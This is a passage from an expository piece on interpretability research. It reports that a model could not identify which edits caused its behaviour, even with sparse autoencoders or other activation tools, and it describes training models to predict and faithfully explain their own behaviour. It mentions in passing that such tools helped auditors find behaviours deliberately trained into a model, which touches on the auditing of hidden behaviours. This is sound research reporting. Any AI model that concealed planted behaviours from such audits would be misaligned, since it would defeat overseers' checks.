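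Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict which edits would change the behaviour. It did no better with sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders or a third tool that answers questions about activations than with the conversation alone. The tools usually picked up both the concept and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal relation for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. One would expect this from associational tools, although Karvonen and colleagues note that these tools have helped auditors find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

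The measured results of edits can also serve as training data. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes rewarding a model for mentioning an added detail only if the detail changed its answer. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour, and the predictions improved on new behaviours and on prompts from a different source. Training them to write full explanations of their behaviour gave mixed results.
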